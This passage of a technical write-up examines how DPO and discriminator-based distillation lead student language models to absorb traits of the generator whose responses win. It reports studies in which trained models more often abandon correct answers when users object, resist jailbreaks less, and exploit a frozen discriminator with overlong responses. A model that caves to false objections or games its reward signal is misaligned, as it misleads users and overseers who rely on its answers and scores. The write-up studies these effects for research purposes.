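The clearest evidence that DPO teaches the difference between two generators comes from a test of sycophancy. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model answered correctly. They then objected to the answers, for instance with "Are you sure?", and counted how often a model switched to a wrong one.

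Olmo 3 7B Instruct did so 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. Its preference data contained 125,000 pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, 125,000 judged pairs from a pool of 23 models, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. Training on the fixed Qwen pairs alone gave a rate of 35%. When the labels were reversed, so that the smaller model's responses were the chosen ones, the rate was 0.6%. Training on the judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full dataset's increase.

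The data contained no examples of the behavior. Only 4% of the pairs came from multi-turn conversations. The user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs, and the model never wrongly accepted the correction. Chosen responses agreed with the user's stance no more often than rejected ones did. When only one response in a pair accepted a user's false claim, it was usually the rejected one.

The generators themselves did differ. Qwen3 32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on different pairs and found that

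log(s_c/s_r)

predicted 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy, where s_c and s_r are the rates of the chosen and rejected generators. This follows the form of the ideal score for fixed pairs, log C(y) − log R(y). Ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone had less than half of DPO's effect, so the contrast with the rejected generator evidently matters.

Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for sycophancy did not reduce it, even though the method used to pick them had worked for another unwanted behavior.

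Geng and colleagues may have seen the same effect in their safety tests. After Tülu was trained on Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B, its average resistance to jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. The larger Qwen model is less resistant than the smaller one (57.6% against 71.1%), and they suggest that Tülu learned this difference. The prompts probably contributed too, since resistance also fell to 79.1% with the judged pool.

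Reversing the labels is a strong test because the prompts and responses stay the same, but it doesn't show that a recognizable style carries the trait. In Blank's experiments, larger models tended to be more sycophantic, so pairs with a larger gap in sycophancy may also have differed more in ability and in many other ways.

None of these studies changes source cues alone. A direct test would use judged pairs from two generators to build two datasets with the same prompts and the same differences in quality. Each generator would win half the pairs in the first dataset, and one generator would win nearly all of them in the second. Using a single generator for both responses, or having a third model rewrite them, would also weaken the link between source and label, but either change could affect response quality too.

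### When the reward is a source classifier by design

One training method deliberately rewards a model for writing responses that look like another model's. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used it to train a student model to imitate GPT-5 from GPT-5's text alone. Developers usually fine-tune the student on the teacher's responses. They instead trained a discriminator, a copy of the student that outputs a score, using the Bradley-Terry loss with GPT-5's response always chosen and the student's always rejected. The student then learned by reinforcement learning to write responses that scored highly, while the discriminator kept training on the student's latest responses.

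The method worked better than fine-tuning. On a test set of chat prompts, GPT-4o gave Qwen2.5 14B a score of 50.0 before training, 50.6 after fine-tuning and 52.1 after training with the discriminator. GPT-5 scored 51.7. Some of this gain may be due to length, because the student's average response grew from 322 to 439 tokens, while GPT-5's averaged 329. But human annotators also preferred the new models in most comparisons. Rewarding text for looking like the teacher's can therefore improve quality when the teacher is better than the student.

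When Chi and colleagues instead trained the discriminator first and then froze it, after about 300 steps the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled GPT-5's.

Suppose the toy teacher opens with "Certainly" 70% of the time and the toy student 40% of the time, so the discriminator gives "Certainly" a higher score. If the discriminator stays fixed, the student gets the highest reward by opening with "Certainly" every time. If the discriminator keeps training, "Certainly" becomes a sign of the student once the student uses it more than 70% of the time, and the discriminator then gives it a lower score. The score only measures how the teacher differs from the particular student responses used for comparison. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also derives this dependence mathematically.

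The discriminator can also tell the student's responses from GPT-5's too easily to give useful feedback. Chi and colleagues normally fine-tuned the student on GPT-5's responses before the main training. When they skipped this step for Qwen2.5 7B, its score fell from 50.8 to 49.7, which they attribute to this problem. Wang and colleagues similarly found that very separable pairs make poor training data.

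Ordinary reward models are closer to the frozen discriminator, because developers usually train them once on a fixed dataset. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes a similar point about preference training on fixed pairs from teachers, which may not include any responses from the current student. A reward model that has learned to recognize the model whose responses usually win could therefore keep rewarding that model's habits long after the student has begun to exaggerate them. But the long responses don't prove that source cues are especially dangerous, because a student can also exploit a frozen reward model that has learned something else.
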